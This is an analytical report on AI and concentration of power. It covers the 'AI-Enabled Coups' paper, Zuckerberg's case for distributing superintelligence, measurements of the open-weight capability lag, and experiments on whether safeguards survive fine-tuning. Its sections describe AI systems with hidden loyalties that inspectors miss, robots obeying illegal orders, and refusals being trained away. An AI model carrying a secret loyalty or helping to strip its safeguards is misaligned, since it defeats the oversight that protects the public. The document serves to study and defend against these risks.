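*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. It assumes AI systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, far beyond the abilities of systems that existed at the time.

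Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. Advanced AI could replace these people with systems loyal to one person. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so a demand that military robots obey the president may sound legitimate. If a contractor trains the robots to follow both the law and the president, with no clear rule for when they conflict, some robots may follow an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. A coup might not need many robots. Davidson and colleagues note that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967.

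An AI system could also appear to serve the public while secretly serving the chief executive of the company that built it. If AI systems do most of that company's research, the executive could have each generation build the same loyalty into the next, until it reaches systems that an army uses. Inspectors might not find the loyalty. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams with access to the training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. This is one reason the difference between open-weight and open-source models matters, since most developers who publish weights don't release the training data.

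The remaining danger is exclusive access to the best models. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and employees get versions with few safety restrictions. If AI takes over AI research, far fewer employees may need such access, perhaps only the company's leaders. Davidson and colleagues cite a forecast by Davidson that gives a 40% chance that software improvements alone would then produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months. In that case, a four-month lead would be like having ChatGPT when everyone else had GPT-2. Someone with sole access to such a system could use it to plan a coup or to build hidden loyalties into other systems.

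Publishing a model's weights helps most against exclusive access, though the developer still has that access until it publishes. It doesn't stop an army from buying obedient robots. It might also help a ruler who wants a surveillance tool, because he could fine-tune a downloaded model after a closed company had refused the work.

Davidson and colleagues say that making every capability public would do the most to prevent exclusive access, but they don't recommend it because some capabilities are dangerous in themselves. They would share strategic capabilities widely, but give hacking capabilities first to the people who secure critical systems. They say employees and auditors should have access to the AI systems that do AI research, so that nobody can build a hidden loyalty into those systems. They would keep military capabilities restricted, with several government bodies overseeing them.

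### Zuckerberg's balance-of-power argument

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for spreading the technology much more widely in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated August 10, 2026. He assumes that superintelligence will arrive within a few years. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have conflicting values, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone.
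2. People and institutions with competing interests check one another, provided none is far stronger than the rest.
3. A person, company or government that alone had superintelligence would be far stronger than the rest, and so would a superintelligence that answered to nobody.
4. If everyone had superintelligence, they would check one another again.
5. Therefore the safest course is to give it to everyone.

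Zuckerberg concludes from this that the "most dangerous scenario" is one where leading labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves, even in the name of safety.

His two main examples are law and cybersecurity. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. If only one person had a superintelligence for cybersecurity, that person could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, they would use it to strengthen their systems and be safer.

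It's plausible that sole possession of superintelligence would be dangerous, and the mechanisms Davidson and colleagues describe support this. It's much less clear that giving everyone superintelligence would restore the balance. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* argues that giving everyone an AI lawyer wouldn't equalise money, time or evidence, and might flood the courts with machine-written claims, which would favour whoever could afford the best checking.

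The two sides in court might not even have equally good AI lawyers. The same model can perform very differently depending on how much compute it uses to answer. Davidson and colleagues mention that OpenAI's o1 went from about 20% to about 80% on a mathematics test when it had more compute. Zuckerberg proposes a free version for everyone, with an auction for people who want more compute. A tenant and a law firm on opposite sides might therefore have the same model, but the firm could pay for a hundred times as much compute. Downloading the weights wouldn't close this gap, because the tenant would still need hardware to run them.

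Zuckerberg's cybersecurity example has the problem of attack and defence discussed earlier, and it also relies on unequal access. He expects defenders to have more compute than attackers, and in some cases more advanced models, and he wants labs to give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can protect critical systems early. This is a sensible precaution, but it gives the state an advantage, and Davidson and colleagues count heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to stage a coup using AI. Zuckerberg also worries about government tyranny, but his main answer is private agents for individuals, which wouldn't by themselves stop an army of obedient robots.

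### Access to an agent and control of a model

Most of the distribution Zuckerberg describes would happen through personal agents that Meta supplies. He also supports open models, but he promises only "some" of them. So even if his argument for wide access is right, it doesn't follow that developers should publish the weights of their strongest models.

Serious Insights objects that a person can have a free agent and still depend on the company that controls the model, its updates and its rules. It argues that people need a practical way to move to another provider and take the agent's accumulated knowledge of them along. Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which even Meta couldn't see a user's information. That would protect against snooping, but it wouldn't let users decide how the agent behaves or keep a version that Meta had replaced, both of which they could do by running a downloaded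 model.

Open weights don't guarantee variety. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agrees with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important. But Lane also says, in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026), that if everyone used systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open. A billion agents based on one model could also share its flaws.

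Zuckerberg's answer to concerns about flaws is that people won't trust agents that act against their interests, so if billions of people come to use and scrutinise them, developers will have solved the problem of making AI serve individuals. But people can trust an agent that isn't trustworthy. An agent with a hidden loyalty would behave well for years, and popularity would make it more dangerous. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation, doubts that anyone could control AI much smarter and faster than people, and wants governments to pause its development.

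### When one system improves itself

Zuckerberg describes a serious difficulty for his own argument. Once AI systems can recursively improve themselves, any lab that doesn't devote substantial compute to this will fall behind. He writes that a system working on its own efficiency might get at least 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. It could then outweigh everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's compute.

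For example, suppose the world has 100 units of hardware and one lab has five. If that lab becomes 100 times more efficient and nobody else improves, it has the equivalent of 500 units, about 5.3 times the 95 held by everyone else combined. If it started with only one unit, it would still have slightly more than everyone else, with the equivalent of 100 units against 99.

The others could recover if they made similar improvements quickly. They would need to become about 5.3 times more efficient to draw level with the first lab. If they became 20 times more efficient, they would have the equivalent of 1,900 units against its 500. If they reached the full 100 times, the ratio would return to the original 95 to 5. The danger therefore depends on how long the lab has the improvement to itself and what it can do in that time. (A hundredfold gain in efficiency may not bring a hundredfold gain in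 power. Some of it may just produce the same answers more cheaply, and a lab still needs factories and people to do many things in the physical world.)

Zuckerberg's solution is for Meta and other companies with the same aims to build so much compute that they can keep up in self-improvement while using most of it for people's own goals. Suppose these companies have 60 units of compute, and use 12 for self-improvement and 48 for people. If a rival with five units finds the hundredfold gain first, it has the equivalent of 500 units against their 60, however they divide them. More hardware may help them find the improvement sooner, but using most of it for people doesn't protect anyone if a rival finds it first.

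Zuckerberg also suggests that several labs might reach self-improvement at about the same time and keep each other in check, though he admits there may be no way to expect benevolence from a superintelligence that people don't direct. He argues that an AI that directs its own goals isn't inherently harmful as long as the balance of power favours people. But such an AI could upset that balance, as the figures show.

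Open weights could in principle help a great deal here. If the leading lab published its improved model, everyone could run it and the ratio would soon return to 95 to 5. But the lab would have to give up a fivefold advantage over the rest of the world, and an older model's weights would be little help against a system 100 times more efficient. If the lab did publish, power would again depend on who owned the hardware. A company with 40% of the chips would have 40% of the effective compute, while a person with a laptop would have almost none. Dario Amodei made the same objection in an exchange on X in August 2026, writing that open weights simply shift some of the concentration to those with the most compute and chips, who are roughly the frontier labs and perhaps the hardware companies.

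### Limiting power by law and divided control

Amodei has expressed discomfort with how suddenly and accidentally power has concentrated in the AI industry (Angelo, 2026). He thinks AI tends to concentrate power whatever governments do, but he says this is very different from claiming that only one or a few companies will exist (Fortune, 2026). He calls the choice between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely a false one. Courts can seem stuffy and elitist, he writes, but they protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. In his view, fair rules could likewise restrain the frontier companies and still leave room for open-weight models.

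Critics answer that the frontier companies would benefit from those rules. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that only rich companies could afford independent testing. Amodei replies that the rules Anthropic favours exempt smaller developers or subject them to less strict tests. California's SB 53, for example, exempts companies below $500 million in revenue. These exemptions answer much of the objection about cost, though a small developer's most capable open model might still have to pass the tests.

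Davidson and colleagues suggest ways to divide control that don't require publishing weights. Different teams in a company could handle different stages of training, so that no single person could insert a hidden loyalty into a model. Outside auditors could examine the training data and code as well as the model. Armies could buy AI from several suppliers, and no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. These measures address a model's loyalties, which publishing weights mostly doesn't. They also cover models used only inside a company, where the programmer antirez expects the first serious AI accident. Belshaw's *The concentration of power in AI labs* summarises Alex Chalmers's argument that decentralisation works only within a framework that sets boundaries and allows intervention when something goes wrong.

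But a leader who is seizing power may dismantle the safeguards first, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. The permanence of published weights is an advantage here, because a government can abolish an auditor or order a company to cut off its customers, but it can't easily retrieve millions of copies of a model. Bostrom made a related point when he considered being open early and closing once AI became dangerous. A developer who can close at any time hasn't made a credible commitment to share the benefits. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warned that restrictions on model development could also be impossible to undo, and could create a power imbalance severe enough to destroy society.

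Authoritarian governments complicate both approaches because they can download open models and ignore other countries' audits. In the July statement that Anthropic published, Amodei wrote that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and security ministry. Publishing American weights wouldn't reveal such a model or force anyone to share it. Publishing them might help China's neighbours keep up, if they had the compute, but it would also help the Chinese government.

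In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) asks Amodei to support a law requiring companies to release the weights of any model they offer to the public, with an exemption for internal and research models. This would do a lot to reduce developers' market power, since customers could run the newest models on sale without depending on the companies that made them. But a developer that had to release the weights of its best model on the day it started selling it might use the model only internally instead, which Zuckerberg considers the most dangerous course.

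## Measurements of the gap between open and closed models

Researchers use the term "capability lag" for the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. A developer that keeps its strongest model to itself has an advantage only for that long. Most estimates of the lag for 2026 are between three and eight months, and they differ largely because the testers measured different things.

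### Matching scores and subtracting dates

Testers measure an open-weight model's lag by giving it tasks, finding the earliest closed model that did equally well, and subtracting the closed model's release date from the open-weight model's. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, did this for hacking in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test.

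One test was a set of 70 short tasks, each on one skill, such as cryptography or working out how a finished program functions. Eighteen suited a technical person with little knowledge of security, and eight called for more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at every level of difficulty. Both closed models came out on February 5, 2026, and Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on June 16, so the lag was 131 days.

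The other was an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released 204 days earlier, in November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months. Its internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

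When the gap is measured by subtracting dates, a very small difference in scores can change the result a lot. The best closed score goes up in jumps, whenever a company releases a better model. Suppose it is 100 from January 1 and 110 from June 1. An open model released on July 1 with a score of 100 is six months behind. With a score of 101 it would be one month behind, because no closed model had reached 101 before June, though it would still be nine points below the best one.

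An open model can match a closed model's score within a few months and still be much less capable than the best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scores 51 on a general index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. GPT-5.4 had reached that score 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

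### Estimates of general ability

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tests models on a wider range of subjects and combines the results using a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI fits these values to all the results, then reports abilities on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success.

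CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April, at 800 points on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro matched models only two months old, and on AISI's short hacking tasks it was five months behind. CAISI's figure is probably a better guide to general ability than DeepSeek's, since CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and included some that developers couldn't have trained on.

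The same thing happened with GLM-5.2. Z.ai said that its coding ability was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.7 was then two months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found general ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from six months before, and hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which agrees with AISI's short tasks. On CAISI's own unpublished programming test, PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, while Opus 4.6 had scored 60%. These are some of CAISI's scores, in per cent, for GLM-5.2 and three stronger closed models:

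| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing reported bugs in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
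| Turning known browser flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 scores about half as high as GPT-5.5 on the tests in the last two rows. The gap appears closed in the first two rows because those tests are now too easy to separate good models from better ones.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, averaged the lag across every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model so far and looked for the latest leading closed model that was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This rule favours open models, because uncertain scores make it easier for them to count as having caught up. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the average rose to six months.

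Mozilla got a similar figure from data on task length collected by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. METR rates a model by how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. By this measure, closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones. Task length for closed models had been doubling every 5.5 months, and a factor of 1.74 is about 0.8 of a doubling, so open models were 4.4 months behind.

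Mozilla also found that task length was doubling faster for open models, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But there is good reason not to rely on this kind of forecast. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) extended the trend on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that the gap would disappear on the date in its title. Dborin didn't take the result very seriously, because the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed almost flat, at just under five months.

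### The figures from October to December 2026

The gap remained on December 3, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which used another Artificial Analysis index that allows comparisons over several years. The best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and by this measure it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

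Lags on particular skills were mostly longer. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photos of IKEA furniture being assembled.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, about five months before Kimi K3.1 Pro's open weights came out. AISI thinks the gap has "broadly held" since July.

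It is hard to find a steady trend in these measurements. The lag AISI measured for hacking shortened between 2025 and 2026, while Epoch's general average rose from three months (January 2023 to October 2025) to four months in early 2026. Both open and closed models have clearly become more capable, so a five-month lag in 2026 gives everyone access to far stronger hacking tools than the same lag did in 2024.

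### What the measurements miss

All these estimates count from the day a closed model became available to customers, sometimes months after its developer began using it. If a developer used a model for three months before releasing it, and an open model matched it four months after release, users of open models were seven months behind the developer's own staff. Epoch also leaves out models without enough public test results, and notes that leading closed labs don't always release their best models.

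Open developers have unreleased models too. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October and published the weights in November. October is the better date for measuring how far Moonshot is behind Anthropic, but criminals couldn't download the model until November, so the later date is better for assessing that risk.

Developers also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* compared 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Epoch sees the same pattern and thinks that open developers may be working harder to raise their scores on public tests. The shorter estimates are therefore probably too short.

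Using one set of tests for the whole period doesn't solve the problem. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that tests that were hard in 2023 are too easy to separate today's models, while models from 2023 score so low on today's hard tests that their ranking means little.

The gap seems larger on long tasks than on short ones. In AISI's network attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or was bad at keeping a long plan going. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, leans towards the second explanation for Kimi K3, attributing the remaining gap more to reliability over long operations than to knowledge. Small differences in reliability at each step compound over a long task. A model that can't recover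 from mistakes will complete 32 steps in a row about 72% of the time if it gets each step right 99% of the time, but only about 19% of the time if it gets each step right 95% of the time.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests in the newsletter Import AI (2026) that open models can do very well on tests but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. Clark's company sells closed models, but Mozilla, which campaigns for open ones, also reports that open models have weaknesses with long texts. When models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%.

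Running cost, however, favors the open models. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, whatever they cost. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run at the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. V4 Pro got less far on average, but an attacker could make 71 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.5, and may need only one to succeed.

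Part of that saving comes from comparing V4 Pro with large, expensive models. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap closed model of similar ability, and found that V4 Pro cost less on five of seven tests. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

### Why the lag is so short

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, which has far fewer AI chips than the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

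But it takes much less compute to reach a given level of capability after another model has already reached it. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. The model scored about the same on Epoch's general index as xAI's closed Grok 4 had six months earlier. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, which it calls speculative, is 5 × 10^26 operations, or about 86 times as many. Kimi K2.5 used about a quarter as much compute as the original GPT-4 and scored far higher.

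Published research partly explains why the gap is short. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017. OpenAI showed with o1 that a model could be trained to reason, but didn't publish how. DeepSeek's R1 was still only 130 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's count. DeepSeek then described its method in a paper, so the next developer didn't have to rediscover it.

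The disputed explanation is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building a platform for large-scale distillation of American models. On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

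An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports similar doubts from Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, and from Lambert. Ball didn't think Kimi K3's performance could be "explained away by distillation". His doubt is somewhat more credible because OpenAI would benefit if people believed its rivals had only copied existing models. Lambert thinks people overstate distillation's effect, and that it matters less as training methods change.

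The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's pattern of abilities may be a clue to whether it was distilled from closed models. Closed models refuse many requests for help with hacking, so a model distilled from them should gain plenty of general skill but little skill at attacks. Kimi K3 fits this pattern, since it did much worse than the newest closed models in a joint British and American hacking test. However, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. Its developer, Z.ai, may have trained that skill itself, or obtained answers that the closed models' safeguards failed to block.

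Even if all the accusations are true, they don't show how many months distillation saved. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the stronger model's answers. If distillation is the main reason the lag is short, closed developers could lengthen it by catching customers who collect answers in bulk, or by limiting who can use a new model. Those measures would do little to slow a developer that relies on published methods and its own experiments.

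### What a few months are worth

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. Anthropic tried to use it this way in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. They found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). About five months after the announcement, the paper reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its restrictions worked, but the episode gives some idea of how long such a head start lasts.

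Five months may be enough time for organisations that patch quickly, but not for slower ones. A short lag also limits what one developer can achieve by withholding a model. In the earlier example with invented figures, publishing a model added 0.3 successful attacks a year. If another developer will publish an equivalent in five months, keeping the first model closed prevents 0.3 × 5/12, or about 0.13 attacks. The benefit is larger if defenders use those months to fix flaws permanently, which depends on whether they have access to the model while it is closed.

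None of this applies directly to biology. AISI warns that its results apply only to hacking. A head start of a few months would also add little to a vaccine programme that takes years.

The lag also depends on developers continuing to publish their models. Uren reported in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions on new open-weight models. By Raschka's figures for December 3, the lag would have been 177 days instead of 93 without any Chinese models, if Ergo was the best remaining open model at the time. A Chinese decision to stop publishing could therefore give defenders about three more months, which no American company could do by withholding its own model.

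## Experiments on safeguards in downloadable models

If developers could build safeguards that stayed in place after a download, the short lag between closed and open-weight models would matter less. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this, and most have failed when other people tested them.

People who run their own copy of a model escape filters, monitoring and account bans, and Tse and colleagues point out that they can also leave out the software that labels text or images as AI-made. The only safeguards left are those in the model's weights. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or try to keep it from learning dangerous material.

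### Why refusals come off easily

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training, from trillions of tokens of text. Developers teach it to refuse harmful requests much later, by fine-tuning it on far fewer examples. This changes how the model responds to a request for help with a weapon but leaves most of its knowledge in place, and a little more training can undo the refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities.

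Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that it took very little to remove the safeguards from downloadable models. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, summarise several in which a few steps of fine-tuning removed a model's refusals. In each step, software runs the model on a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights once. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. A hospital that fine-tunes a model to write medical notes may end up with one that refuses fewer dangerous requests, even if the notes contain nothing harmful.

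Attackers often don't need to fine-tune a model themselves. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already has thousands of models whose safeguards were deliberately removed. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of compute and expertise, so they expect well-resourced groups to pose most of this risk. But these requirements stop protecting people once one group publishes a model without its safeguards, because anyone can then download it.

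### Defences that failed in other people's tests

Several groups have tried to make safeguards harder to train away. One method, TAR, first suppresses a model's knowledge of weapons and then trains the model to withstand simulated attacks. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reported that attackers couldn't remove these safeguards even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, and in some tests after up to 5,000 steps.

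Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, protected by TAR. Before the attacks, the model scored about 25% on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, which is what guessing would give. They ran each attack five times with the original software, changing only the random choices made during training. The most successful run of each attack raised the score above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR was applied. The original paper had reported that two of these three attacks failed completely. A second method, RepNoise, also failed in some repeated runs, although its developers had reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples.

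TAR also badly damaged the model's ordinary abilities. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 74% to 5%, and it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. Few developers would want to publish such a model, even if the safeguard had lasted.

These two failures were fairly typical. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) found that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. In tests by other researchers, the best defences applied after pretraining lasted only several hundred steps.

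Part of the problem is that everyone used different tests. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, put 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, through the same nine kinds of tampering. For each model and each kind, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result. They scored answers to dangerous requests from 0 to 1 according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. An attack counted only if it cost the model no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that condition, an attack can produce a model that agrees to everything and helps nobody. (In one such case, the model's general knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%.)

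Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also reduced the model's score on the general knowledge test from about 45% to 18%. Larger models were no safer. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93 after an attack that used 64 examples.

Some defences did better when Hossain and colleagues made the attack much weaker, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples. Under those conditions, a defence called Booster reduced one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such methods may help a hospital that accidentally damages its model's refusals, but they offer little protection against somebody who is trying to remove those refusals.

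### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep a model from learning about dangerous biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from the full collection of documents, and others from collections with the relevant biology removed.

The filter has one or two steps. Software first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a blocklist, which another language model compiled from 24,453 documents on dangerous biology. The stricter version of the filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in the shorter final stage. The milder version sent flagged documents from the final stage to a small model trained to recognise dangerous biology, which cleared about half of them for training. Checking the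 documents took less than 1% of the compute used for training. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on the same amount.

O'Brien and colleagues tested their models with questions about harmless topics closely related to biological weapons. A model can score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test by always choosing the longest answer, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a version where the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss on general tests of other academic subjects, common sense and reading.

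O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, which took around 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. The filtered models resisted this attack, which used more than ten times as much training as the best earlier defences had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either. But the same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence added after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

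Leaving knowledge out of a model is a longer-lasting safeguard than training it to refuse, because the attacker has to teach the model the subject, whereas removing a refusal only restores access to what the model already contains. But O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not many, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands more. Casper and colleagues write that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

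The harder part may be getting good training material. The biology documents were part of a larger set of data and tests that cost over $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues infer that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help, and that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble than their substitute. These obstacles would stop many amateurs but not a government, and whoever paid for the material could still share the finished model.

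### When the missing facts are in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions that were hard for non-experts but easy for anyone with the summary of the right scientific paper. With the summary in the prompt, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but every combination of defences failed when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

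This is a serious weakness, because many models now search the web by themselves. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model may not add much if an attacker can find the right documents, since the attacker could read them without it. That argument is less convincing when the attacker can find a paper but can't understand it. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than non-experts at finding answers in their field, so a model that never learned virology may also be worse at searching for it. They knew of no direct test of this in large models. How much filtering protects the public depends heavily on whether it is true, and also on how much of the dangerous material is online.

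Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering an entire scientific field out of the training data can produce a lasting safeguard, but filtering out a very narrow topic doesn't. One attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's gpt-oss had no useful effect. The researchers caution that such results are hard to compare because developers often don't disclose how much text they removed.

Filtering also doesn't reliably stop a model from producing abuse or agreeing to harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because such behaviour needs no precise knowledge, whereas facts about a particular virus come from a small share of the documents. They also tried teaching models false biology instead of just leaving out accurate biology. This didn't help much, and often raised the filtered models' test scores.

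Hacking may be the hardest case for data filtering. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the person wants to patch it or exploit it, and a developer can't remove everything about programming from a model meant to write software. Later training can also add the skill. Z.ai more than doubled GLM's score for turning software flaws into attacks without changing the base model, so filtering only the pretraining data might not have prevented the increase.

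### Modules that a developer can delete

Another drawback of filtering is that it removes virology that vaccine researchers need. A developer who wants one model for them and another for the public would have to train both, at great expense. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a way to get both from a single training run.

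Roland and colleagues add four small modules to each layer of a language model, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stands in for specialised code. When the training software reaches a virology paper, it switches on the virology module and always updates it, but updates the shared part of the model only about half the time. Most of what the model learns about virology therefore ends up in that module. The developer can keep the module for approved researchers and delete it from the version for everyone else, including any published weights.

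In their main experiment, an 800-million-parameter model trained this way kept the wanted subjects and lost the others about as well as models trained separately on filtered data. One training run produced five versions of the model, whereas filtering required five runs. When only half the training documents were labelled by subject, the modular model lost much more of the unwanted knowledge than a filtered one. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled documents on that subject.

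In an earlier experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues compared deleting a module with unlearning, which tries to suppress knowledge in a finished model. They treated topics such as alien encounters as the dangerous material, removed them, and then tried to restore them with a small amount of fine-tuning. They scored each model against an ordinary one trained on all the stories. A score of 0.78 means a model predicts the text as well as the ordinary one did after 78% of its training.

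| Method | Topics to keep | Topics to remove | Removed topics after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Deleting modules | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Unlearning | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Scores for the removed topics were high even before the attack, because a story about aliens uses mostly the same language as any other story. A little fine-tuning brought back nearly everything that unlearning had removed.

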